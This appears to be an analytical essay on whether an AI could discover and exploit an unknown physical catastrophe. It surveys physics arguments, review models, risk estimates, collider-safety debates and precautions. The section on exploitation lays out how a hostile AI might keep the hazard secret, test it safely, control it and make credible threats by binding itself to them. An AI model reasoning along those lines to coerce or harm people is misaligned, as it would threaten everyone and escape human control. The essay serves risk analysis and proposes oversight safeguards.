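Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple procedures that are easy to carry out, nearly impossible to police, and destructive enough to end humanity or do catastrophic damage. He thinks some may exist that nobody has found. He cites Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, who said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but nothing in his experience suggested that an amount of metal small enough to carry could destroy a city, and the physics that explained it was only a few decades old.

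Nielsen expects such surprises to come largely from emergent phenomena, such as fire, superfluids and nuclear chain reactions, which appear when many parts obeying simple rules act together. Someone could know how single atoms behave and still not foresee any of these phenomena. So although he allows for new kinds of reaction and new phases of matter, he is mostly concerned with unsuspected consequences of the laws of physics, possibly ones we already know. He adds that the laws alone don't determine which recipes exist. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic also depends on people's immune systems.

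He also points out that destructive energy is cheap. An explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT releases about 4 trillion joules, which would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Nuclear weapons are hard to make for other reasons, such as the scarcity of the materials. But at the same price, the 20 million megatons needed to ignite Weaver and Wood's imaginary ocean would cost about $1,000 trillion, several times the world's yearly economic output. An affordable trigger could do global damage only if the surroundings supplied most of the energy, or if the effect kept multiplying.

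For most of his life Nielsen assumed that science would not turn up anything of this kind, but he now thinks the past century of science and technology should make people seriously doubt that assumption. He also expects most possible technologies will never be discovered, no matter how intelligent the searcher is, because there are too many arrangements of matter to try. If he is right, there could be many hazards that no AI will ever find.

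### A century of research in a decade

An AI only slightly better than people at science could still do far more of it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, but they estimated that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched the human total, if the trends of early 2025 continued. This estimate combines a 2.5-fold increase from extra computing hardware with a 10-fold increase from running the models more efficiently.

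Scientific progress grows more slowly than research effort because later discoveries tend to be harder and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. After allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century of progress. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold. They raised the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment, and still thought a century of progress in a decade was more likely than not.

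This is an argument about the average across all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that mathematics and computational biology could advance rapidly while high-energy physics barely sped up. But a hidden hazard would lie in a particular field, and if finding it requires a new measurement, rapid progress elsewhere won't help much. They reply that AI could reanalyse old data and devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best experiments, but somebody would still have to carry those experiments out.

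Faster science would also let a laboratory only months ahead of its rivals know much more than they do. At ten times the historical pace, the first bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. A seven-month lead could then equal the gap between the physics of 1938 and that of 1945. Reviewers would also have less time. Teller asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere three years before the Trinity test, and at the faster pace his colleagues would have had less than four months to answer.

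Most of the weapons that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on known science: engineered germs, swarms of tiny drones, much larger nuclear arsenals, and machines that build objects atom by atom. The forum essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* also emphasises advances in biology and robotics. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that their list omits technologies nobody has imagined, which might be most of them, and that people still don't understand quantum gravity. But they don't claim that understanding it would lead to a weapon.

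Some people in online discussions claim that an AI could make it easy to build superweapons or set off vacuum decay just by answering mathematical questions about the unsolved problems of physics. This version of the worry depends most on unknown physics and has the least support. Nobody in these discussions explains why a better theory of gravity or dark matter would make anything easy to build.

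### What physicists can rule out

The physicist Sean Carroll gives a reason to expect the opposite in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), arguing that we have good reason to think physicists already know all the fundamental laws behind everyday life. He calls these laws the Core Theory, a name he takes from Frank Wilczek, one of the Brookhaven reviewers. The theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity, but it doesn't cover places where gravity is extremely strong.

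Plenty of scientists have thought their theories complete and been wrong. Newton's law of gravity gave no hint of where it would fail, and astronomers found out only by observing Mercury's orbit. Carroll thinks that modern particle physics is different because it is an effective field theory, which describes events below a chosen energy, the cutoff, without needing to know what happens above it. If the cutoff is Λ, unknown high-energy processes should change what happens at a lower energy E by a fraction no larger than about

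E ÷ Λ

and often much less. This assumes that quantum mechanics, relativity and a few other well-tested principles hold, and that none of the numbers in the theory is unexpectedly huge.

Carroll puts the cutoff at 10^11 electronvolts because physicists have thoroughly tested individual particle collisions up to that energy. A chemical reaction involves a few electronvolts per particle, so unknown processes should alter it by less than about one part in ten billion. The fusion of deuterium with tritium releases about 1.8 × 10^7 electronvolts, so the same estimate for fusion is about 2 parts in 10,000. Carroll's definition of everyday life includes nuclear reactions and energies up to 10^9 electronvolts per particle.

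An undiscovered particle might still be important if it interacted with ordinary matter. But the theory implies that collisions between ordinary particles should also produce any such particle. An earlier collider at CERN found no sign of an unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10^10 electronvolts that interacts at least as strongly as a neutrino. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10^21 that pass through a person in a lifetime, only about one hits anything. Heavier particles could exist, but they must be rare. If particles with a mass of 10^12 electronvolts were more common than about one in every three litres of space, their gravity would show up in astronomical measurements.

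Carroll concludes that new fundamental physics is unlikely to be useful. The last such discovery used in technology was arguably the pion, a particle discovered in 1947. The particles still to be found either require a multibillion-dollar accelerator to make and vanish almost at once, or interact too weakly to manipulate. An AI with slightly better theories would face the same obstacles. Carroll's argument therefore makes it doubtful that anyone could trigger a catastrophic effect that depends on new physical laws with attainable energy and materials.

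### What known laws leave open

Carroll says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that physicists understand everything built out of the known particles. One loophole he mentions in his own argument is a force that depends on how an object's particles are arranged. He sees little reason to expect such a force, but doesn't know of anyone who has investigated the possibility carefully.

The Core Theory covers all the dangers that scientists discovered late. Chlorine destroys ozone, and deuterium fuses with tritium, at energies far below Carroll's limit. A scientist in 1950 who knew the complete fundamental laws could have missed the danger of CFCs as easily as everyone else did. Ord and colleagues describe both theory errors and model errors, in which somebody leaves out an important part of the system. Carroll's argument makes a theory error less likely at everyday energies, but it does not prevent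 a model error.

It doesn't rule out strangelets either, because they would consist of known quarks held together by a known force. Physicists can write down the equations for that force but can't solve them well enough to say whether strange matter is stable.

Some of the difficulty of predicting how materials behave would remain for any AI. An exact description of 300 particles that can each be in two states may require 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a grain of sand contains vastly more than 300 particles. Scientists therefore use approximations, which work well for some materials and badly for others, and they usually need experiments to find out which. An AI that reasoned better than they do could choose better approximations, but it would often need experiments too.

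The most plausible discovery for an AI with a modest lead is therefore an overlooked consequence of known laws that it could find using approximate calculations and existing data. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of worldwide damage that would require no new physics. If fusion power stations produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. But building the stations would be an enormous and very visible project, so they would make a poor secret weapon.

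### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes and computers. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he wrote that many people in the technology world were warning of this trend, but that he had yet to see a data series showing it. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago.

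He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a global risk researcher who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. Total lethality rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do. One reader replied that a thief doesn't have to pay what a weapon cost to develop.

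Hanson's point is good evidence that cheap, devastating procedures are not common, because a few centuries of science would probably have uncovered one by now if they were. But a steady record is weaker evidence about rare discoveries. Sandberg's curve includes the hydrogen bomb, which nobody could have extrapolated from the explosives of 1900.

Unlike the lone attackers in these comparisons, an AI could do much of the thinking that once took a large team, because developers can run hundreds of copies at once, as Anthropic did in its enzyme search. It would still need somebody to provide the materials and do the physical work.

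Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme scenarios, because equally extreme and unlikely ones may support the opposite policy. Bostrom argues that strong policing and global government could protect civilisation from a devastating discovery. Hanson replies that these measures may create dangers of their own, and that people should look just as hard for those.

### Who would find it first

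Suppose, for illustration, that a hazard exists, that human scientists have a constant chance of finding it each year, and that an AI searches independently at 1.5 times their rate. Then

P(AI finds it first) = 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1) = 0.6

In this model, the 60% chance that the AI finds the hazard first applies only if the hazard exists. If the chance that it exists is one in a million, the chance that it exists and the AI finds it first is 0.6 in a million.

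The model also gives the AI a long head start. If humans alone would take 20 years on average to make a discovery, they would still need another 20 years on average after the AI made it first, however long they had already been working. This is because the model assumes a constant rate of discovery, so past work brings them no closer. Real scientists do make progress towards a discovery, and rival groups often reach one at nearly the same time. The disputes over Claude's enzyme and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof suggest that an AI's head start could be short.

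Human reviewers could use AI too. If one system as good as the rival's searched independently alongside them, the rival's chance of being first would fall from 60 to 37.5 per cent (1.5 ÷ 4). With ten such systems, it would fall to about 9 per cent. In practice, systems trained on much the same literature would probably overlook some of the same things, so ten of them would help less than this. They would also help only if someone asked them to look for hazards.

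All this assumes that no developer gets far ahead. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson thinks intelligence probably improves through many small steps. If he is right, developers could stay fairly close together, and reviewers could have tools nearly as good as anyone else's. Hanson says that examples of single innovations making a big difference might change his view.

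### What a clean review leaves behind

A race is the wrong model for an experiment that experts have already examined. Suppose, again for illustration, that a planned experiment has a 1 per cent chance of hiding a hazard, and that a review would catch it 90 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. Among 10,000 such experiments, 100 would hide a hazard, and the reviewers would catch 90 of them. Another 9,910 would pass, including the 10 dangerous ones they had missed, so

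P(hazard, given a clean review) = 10 ÷ 9,910 ≈ 0.1 per cent

A second, equally good review would reduce this to about 0.01 per cent, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Reviewers often miss the same things because they have read the same papers and rely on the same theories.

In the extreme case, human reviewers find every hazard up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. If a tenth of all hazards lie beyond that limit, the first review still leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of an undetected hazard. Another hundred reviews would not reduce that chance, because every human team would miss the same hazards. In this model, an AI has an advantage only if a hazard is too hard for humans to find but not too hard for the AI.

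The number of hazards in that gap depends on how quickly hazards become rarer as they get harder to discover. The table shows three made-up possibilities, with the human limit set at 100 on an arbitrary scale of difficulty. A 10 per cent lead puts the AI's limit at 110, and a 50 per cent lead puts it at 150.

| Hazards beyond the human limit | Share an AI with a 10% lead could find | Share an AI with a 50% lead could find |
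|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly up to a difficulty of 1,000 | 1% | 6% |
| Number remaining halves every 100 points | 7% | 29% |
| Number remaining halves every 10 points | 50% | 97% |

The same modest lead could let an AI find almost none of what humans missed or half of it, and nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. If we combine the middle row with the figures from the review example, an experiment that had passed review would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of containing an undetected hazard that an AI with a 10 per cent lead could find.

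Giving reviewers equal tools helps more here than in the race. If their AI has the same limit as the rival's, reviewers can find anything the rival can. In the race, the rival would still win more than a third of the time even against equal tools. But if reviewers get an equally good system six months late, the rival has six months to use whatever it has found.

Real discoveries have features of both models. Discovering the danger of CFCs was more like a race, except that hardly anyone had thought to look for it. Discovering the resonance in deuterium–tritium fusion was more like crossing a threshold, but the barrier was a lack of tritium rather than intelligence. In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra's repeated failures on most of Erdős's conjectures suggest that trying again doesn't always make up for limited ability.

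Reviewers also need to know where to look. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance which ones are dangerous. AI could help draw this map, which might let reviewers start before a project was under way. But the map would be just as useful to someone looking for a weapon, so its makers would have to limit who could see it.

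### From discovery to exploitation

An AI that found a hazard would still have to keep the discovery secret long enough to use it. That could be difficult even if it never revealed the details, because knowing that something is possible is a strong clue. Nielsen describes how Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said in a published interview that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb but refused to explain it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. Similarly, an AI that announced a threat would alert every rival laboratory that there was something to find.

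It would also have to be confident that the effect was real, and a full test would be the catastrophe itself. Some processes allow a safer kind of evidence. Suppose each reaction in a small sample sets off k more on average. A single starting reaction then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, so an experimenter can see the danger coming. Enrico Fermi's team used measurements like this in 1942 to predict when the first nuclear reactor would become self-sustaining.

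Other processes give no such warning. According to theory, a bubble of lower-energy space collapses if it is too small, but a slightly larger one grows without limit. Making a thousand small bubbles that collapsed would not prove that a large one could spread, so the AI would have to trust its calculations. Experts who trusted theirs for the Castle Bravo nuclear test were wrong by more than a factor of two. A theory can also fit everything we see in nature and still fail under conditions that exist only in a laboratory. An AI relying on such a theory might cause a disaster by accident, or reveal its hostile plans by attempting something that doesn't work.

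An AI that wanted to gain from the effect, not just cause destruction, would need some control over it. Runaway processes would be the hardest to control, because whatever lets them spread across the planet also makes them hard to aim or stop. If the AI couldn't stop the effect, it could gain only by threatening to use it. An effect it could start, direct and stop would be much more useful, but would have to compete with the weapons MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, most of which need no new discovery about nature.

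Kahn's doomsday machine shows why such threats are hard to make believable. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that a group that values many lives, including its own, can't credibly threaten to destroy them. They worry that dangerous technologies will therefore give an advantage to groups reckless enough to carry out a threat that might kill them too. By the same reasoning, an AI's threats would be more credible if it seemed indifferent to its own survival.

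Advanced AI could weaken this obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might let people or countries make commitments they could not break, such as to retaliate against an attack even if retaliation also hurt them. An AI might use the same technology to make itself unable to back down. Its targets would have to believe that the commitment was real and that the AI could not undo it.

The targets would also have to believe that the effect was real. A full explanation would give away the secret, but MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a possible way around this. Two sides could let AI negotiators exchange secret information, agree on a deal and then forget everything except the result. A trusted AI could check a claimed hazard in the same way and report only whether the claim was true. But a positive answer would confirm that the effect existed, and the targets could then start searching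 for it with their own AI systems.

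## Estimates of unknown hazards and rules for acting on them

Theory doesn't settle how likely these hazards are, so some experts have given their own estimates. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated about a 1 in 30 chance that "unforeseen" human-made risks will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He gave nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse or dystopia from which humanity can never recover. A disaster that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would not count. His unforeseen category is much broader than physics, since it covers every human-made danger that isn't on his list. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that he puts "our most radical scientific experiments" in a separate category,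 "other" risks. He gives that category 1 in 50, and it also includes dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets and aliens. An AI that deliberately used an unknown effect might belong in a third category, unaligned AI, which Ord puts at 1 in 10 but doesn't define precisely.

Nobody can therefore derive a figure for hidden physical hazards from Ord's table. His estimate for unforeseen risk is consistent with a chance of 1 in 300, if such hazards make up a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 300,000, if they make up a ten-thousandth.

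These are his personal judgements, and he warns readers not to treat them as objective or precise. He says each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for unforeseen risks means anything from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. The forum post describes even that range as surprisingly confident. In *The Precipice Revisited*, about four years after the book came out, Ord discussed how four of the biggest risks had changed (climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI), but unforeseen risks were not among the four.

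Fodor (2020) reports that Ord puts the total existential risk at 1 in 6, and that unforeseen and "other" risks make up most of what remains after AI and engineered pandemics. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) objects that experts need facts to support their claims, and that anyone who announces a one-in-six chance of the world ending "has not a clue". This is too harsh on the total, because there is evidence about pandemics and nuclear weapons, but it is fairer as a criticism of the unforeseen category, where the relevant facts are missing by definition. But a planner who refuses to guess still has to decide how much to spend on precautions.

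The forum post's nearest comparison is an informal survey from 2008, which asked about extinction before 2100 and left out several of Ord's risks. Physicists have occasionally given numbers for particular machines, but these are less informative than they look:

- Martin Rees once put the risk from the LHC at no more than 1 in 50 million. Johnson recounts that CERN's John Ellis then contacted Rees, who said he had never made an estimate and didn't believe there was any risk. The figure equals the ten-year limit that Dar and colleagues had calculated for RHIC, so Rees may have been repeating a limit for a different machine.
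- Michelangelo Mangano mentioned a probability below 10^-40 in a talk. He meant the chance that a certain white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, which is not the chance of a disaster.
- According to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe*, Sean Carroll put the chance of the LHC making an Earth-swallowing black hole at far less than one in a trillion trillion. As Ord and colleagues showed, the chance that an argument is flawed would swamp a number that small.

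### Expected deaths

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked how improbable a disaster has to be before an experiment should go ahead. He thought that nobody had seriously examined the question. He took the limit that Dar and colleagues had calculated for ten years of RHIC, 2 × 10^-8, and multiplied it by the world's population, which was then about 6 billion:

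2 × 10^-8 × 6 × 10^9 = 120 expected deaths

The weakest of the Brookhaven reviewers' limits, 10^-5, gives 60,000 expected deaths. Their strongest, 2 × 10^-11, gives about an eighth of a death.

A risk at the limit of 2 × 10^-8 is about as small as an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But if killing everyone is at least 6 billion times as bad as killing one person, that risk is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Kent doubted that the US government would have authorised RHIC if the machine were certain to kill exactly 120 people, and guessed that most people would accept no more than about ten deaths. Álvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

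Kent also compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste. Operators had to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. The equivalent standard for killing everyone is

10^-6 × 5 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^-15 per year

The annual limit of 2 × 10^-9 from Dar and colleagues is about two million times higher. Kent then counted future generations. If the Earth would otherwise support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, each living for 100 years, a catastrophe would kill or prevent the birth of 10^17 people, and the acceptable risk would fall to 10^-22 per year. He admitted that this step was controversial.

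The limits on vacuum decay easily meet both standards, but the strangelet limits do not.

Kent found mistakes in how physicists had described those limits. Dar and colleagues had said that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but a limit of 2 × 10^-9 per year allows an average of one disaster over that period, or a 63 per cent chance of at least one. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven reviewers called a limit of 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent criticised it, but declined to say what limit would be acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the government had approved the machine partly because of the first version.

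In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that the Moon's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The Brookhaven limits are based on an average of one dangerous strangelet made on the Moon by cosmic rays. With that average, there is a 37 per cent chance that they made none and the Moon survived by luck. To be 95 per cent confident, a reviewer would have to allow for an average of three, which triples the limits. The weakest limit would then correspond to 180,000 expected deaths.

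### Limits, estimates and dragons

Kent acknowledged that 120 deaths is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. But he thought that anyone who relies on a limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk were that high. The Brookhaven reviewers eventually relied mainly on theoretical arguments, which Kent chose not to assess. His calculation therefore shows that the strangelet limits could not justify RHIC by themselves, but not that RHIC was dangerous.

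A harder objection is that such a strict standard could forbid almost any research. Kent replied that regulators already enforce limits of one in a million, and that physicists could have greatly tightened the RHIC limits with more theory and some cautious preliminary experiments. If the standard proved unworkable, society could reconsider it.

That answer works for a specific danger such as strangelets, but not for unknown ones. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total risk is below 10^-15 only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 10^-12. Nobody could defend that figure for hazards they haven't thought of, so applying the standard to all possible hazards would stop nearly every new experiment.

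Kent partly accepted another objection, that his standard ignores the benefits of research. An experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 10^-15. He added that this would make a risk worth taking without making it negligible.

Officials at CERN and Brookhaven also discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly 10^-9 per year. Kent found this unconvincing because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not be excused on the grounds that far more people die naturally.

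Some physicists made fun of tiny probabilities. Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* there was a minuscule chance that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up". Johnson calls this a straw man. Quantum mechanics gives a tiny chance to almost anything, including cigarettes turning into dynamite, so such a chance is no reason to worry about one machine more than another. The LHC's critics were worried about a specific mechanism that current theory did not clearly exclude.

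Requiring a specific mechanism is a sensible way to stop imaginary dangers from blocking all research, but it also excludes hidden hazards, because nobody has described how they would work. Society needs another way to decide how much care to take with an experiment.

### Judging the review instead of the physics

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, argued that a judge who can't follow the physics can still assess how likely the physicists are to be wrong. He suggested asking four questions:

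- Is the underlying theory new, or are experts still arguing about it?
- How likely is it that the work contains a mistake in its data, assumptions or calculations?
- Could group loyalty or wishful thinking have led honest people to overlook a problem?
- Do the reviewers have something to gain from a particular answer?

He rejected blanket scepticism. Astronomers once thought that the Sun went round the Earth, but if that were a reason to distrust the LHC's safety case, it would be a reason to distrust all of science, including the critics' arguments.

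One of his examples shows that even careful calculations can be biased. Physicists searching for free quarks got results that closely matched the electric charges they expected. When they repeated the analysis with a random number added to the data and removed only at the end, the match disappeared. Safety reviewers could use the same method with little effort, at least for numerical work.

Johnson worried most about conflicts of interest. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research, and most of the others have friends or colleagues who do. Steven Giddings didn't work for CERN when he and Mangano wrote their paper on black holes, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting position. CERN's chief science officer told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small.

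The conclusion was also worded more strongly as it passed through the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance". In the official safety review, which relied on their paper, this became "no conceivable danger" from black holes. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then described the review as "proof" of safety.

Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, similarly argued against letting US government agencies judge their own experiments. US regulators often act when a private company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. But the Department of Energy started RHIC after its reviewers had described a 1 in 10,000 limit on the risk of destroying the Earth as comfortable. By 2016 the department had upgraded the machine and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

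A citizen would find it hard to challenge such a decision in court. The US federal government is immune from most lawsuits unless Congress has allowed them. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits compensation for negligence but not a court order to stop an activity, and it exempts decisions that involve an agency's discretion. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, could support a challenge, but it contains almost nothing about agencies' own experiments. Congress passed both laws in 1946, before agencies did much large-scale science. CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland and France, and in 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit against the LHC for lack of jurisdiction.

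Johnson thinks courts should hear such cases because judges are independent, have time to study a problem and can make people produce documents. He cites a 1946 decision in which judges stopped a mining company from removing the coal pillars that held up the ground beneath a railway, even though they accepted that an accident might be unlikely.

Courts would probably be better at spotting a biased review than at deciding whether an experiment is dangerous. The physicists' arguments about black holes would have failed several of Johnson's tests, but nobody has yet found their conclusion wrong. A judge who stopped every experiment with a poor safety review would stop many harmless ones. Johnson took no position on whether the LHC should run, though he thought a disaster plausible enough to deserve a hearing.

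An American court could in principle stop a private company's AI-run experiment, because the company would not have the government's immunity. But somebody would have to sue in time, and outsiders may not know that an AI has planned anything unusual.

### What the precautions cost

Other measures don't depend on a lawsuit. Each makes it harder to meet at least one of the conditions for exploiting a hidden hazard.

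| Measure | Main cost | Condition it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review, with an acceptable risk agreed beforehand | Experts' time and some delay | Human reviewers have missed the effect | Reviewers may share the same false assumption |
| Raising energy or scale in stages | Months or years of delay | Somebody can trigger the effect | Some effects give no warning |
| Measuring uncertain quantities first | Laboratory time, sometimes new equipment | Physics permits the effect | Somebody has to know what to measure |
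| Using AI to check safety arguments | Computing, and experts' time on false alarms | Reviewers have missed the effect, and a hostile AI finds it first | Similar AI systems may overlook the same things |
| Restricting publication of a dangerous finding | Slower science and fewer outside checks | An AI can find the effect and use it | Doesn't stop an AI that already knows |

Independent review is probably the most useful safeguard for the effort it takes. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to start reviewing it well before it was due to run, and society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone knew the estimated risk. Independent particle physicists may be hard to find, but two separate teams can still help. Johnson notes that the two groups who studied RHIC found substantial weaknesses in each other's papers, even though both believed the machine was safe.

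Working in stages can hold back research less than scientists fear. The LHC ran at no more than 8 TeV until 2013, well below its design energy of 14 TeV, and still found the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN did this for engineering reasons, but the same schedule could give reviewers time to compare each set of results with their predictions. Staging would help with reactions that build up gradually, but not with vacuum decay.

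Ord distinguishes lowering a risk from discovering that it was always low, as physicists did when they measured nitrogen fusion. Measuring a hazard before an experiment reduces the danger only if a bad result would lead people to cancel or change the experiment, so they should agree beforehand on what result would stop them.

AI-assisted checking is easy to try, but experts would spend most of their effort ruling out false alarms. It would make sense to start with the few experiments that create conditions unlike anything in nature or earlier laboratory work, since an unknown effect is more likely to have gone unnoticed there.

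**Restricting publication** has the most serious drawback, because it also keeps a finding from people who could correct it, as secrecy did with the Los Alamos report on atmospheric ignition. Scientists could withhold the details of how to trigger an effect while publishing enough to warn others, although even a warning would give a clue to anyone looking for a way to cause harm.

A laboratory that lets an AI plan experiments could combine several of these measures. Staff could require human approval for unusual conditions, record every measurement the AI requests, and ask a different system what someone could learn from all the measurements together. The record would help staff detect an AI that hid its purpose behind innocent-looking requests.

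### A reason for precautions but not for a high ranking

A risk can be worth spending money to reduce even if it is a small part of the danger from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of using a hidden hazard to kill everyone this century. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8 expected deaths. If society is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death, it should be willing to spend up to $80 million to remove the risk, which would pay for many reviews.

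The same risk would be one hundred-millionth of Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI. Even a chance of 1 in 10,000, which would justify spending up to $8 trillion, would be a thousandth of his figure. This route would need a probability of perhaps 1 in 100 to rank high among AI risks. Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks doesn't support a probability that high, because it covers every unknown human-made danger and he doesn't say how much of it comes from physics.

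These figures are arguably guesses, and the true probability might be much higher. That is a good reason to investigate further, but it applies equally to other unknown dangers. Researchers who moved from engineered pandemics to hidden physical effects would be leaving a threat with known mechanisms to study one with no known mechanism.

The best precautions avoid this choice because they protect against other dangers too. Requiring human approval for unusual experiments and recording what an AI orders would also make it harder for an AI to develop a dangerous germ, so a laboratory could justify both even if no hidden physical hazard exists.
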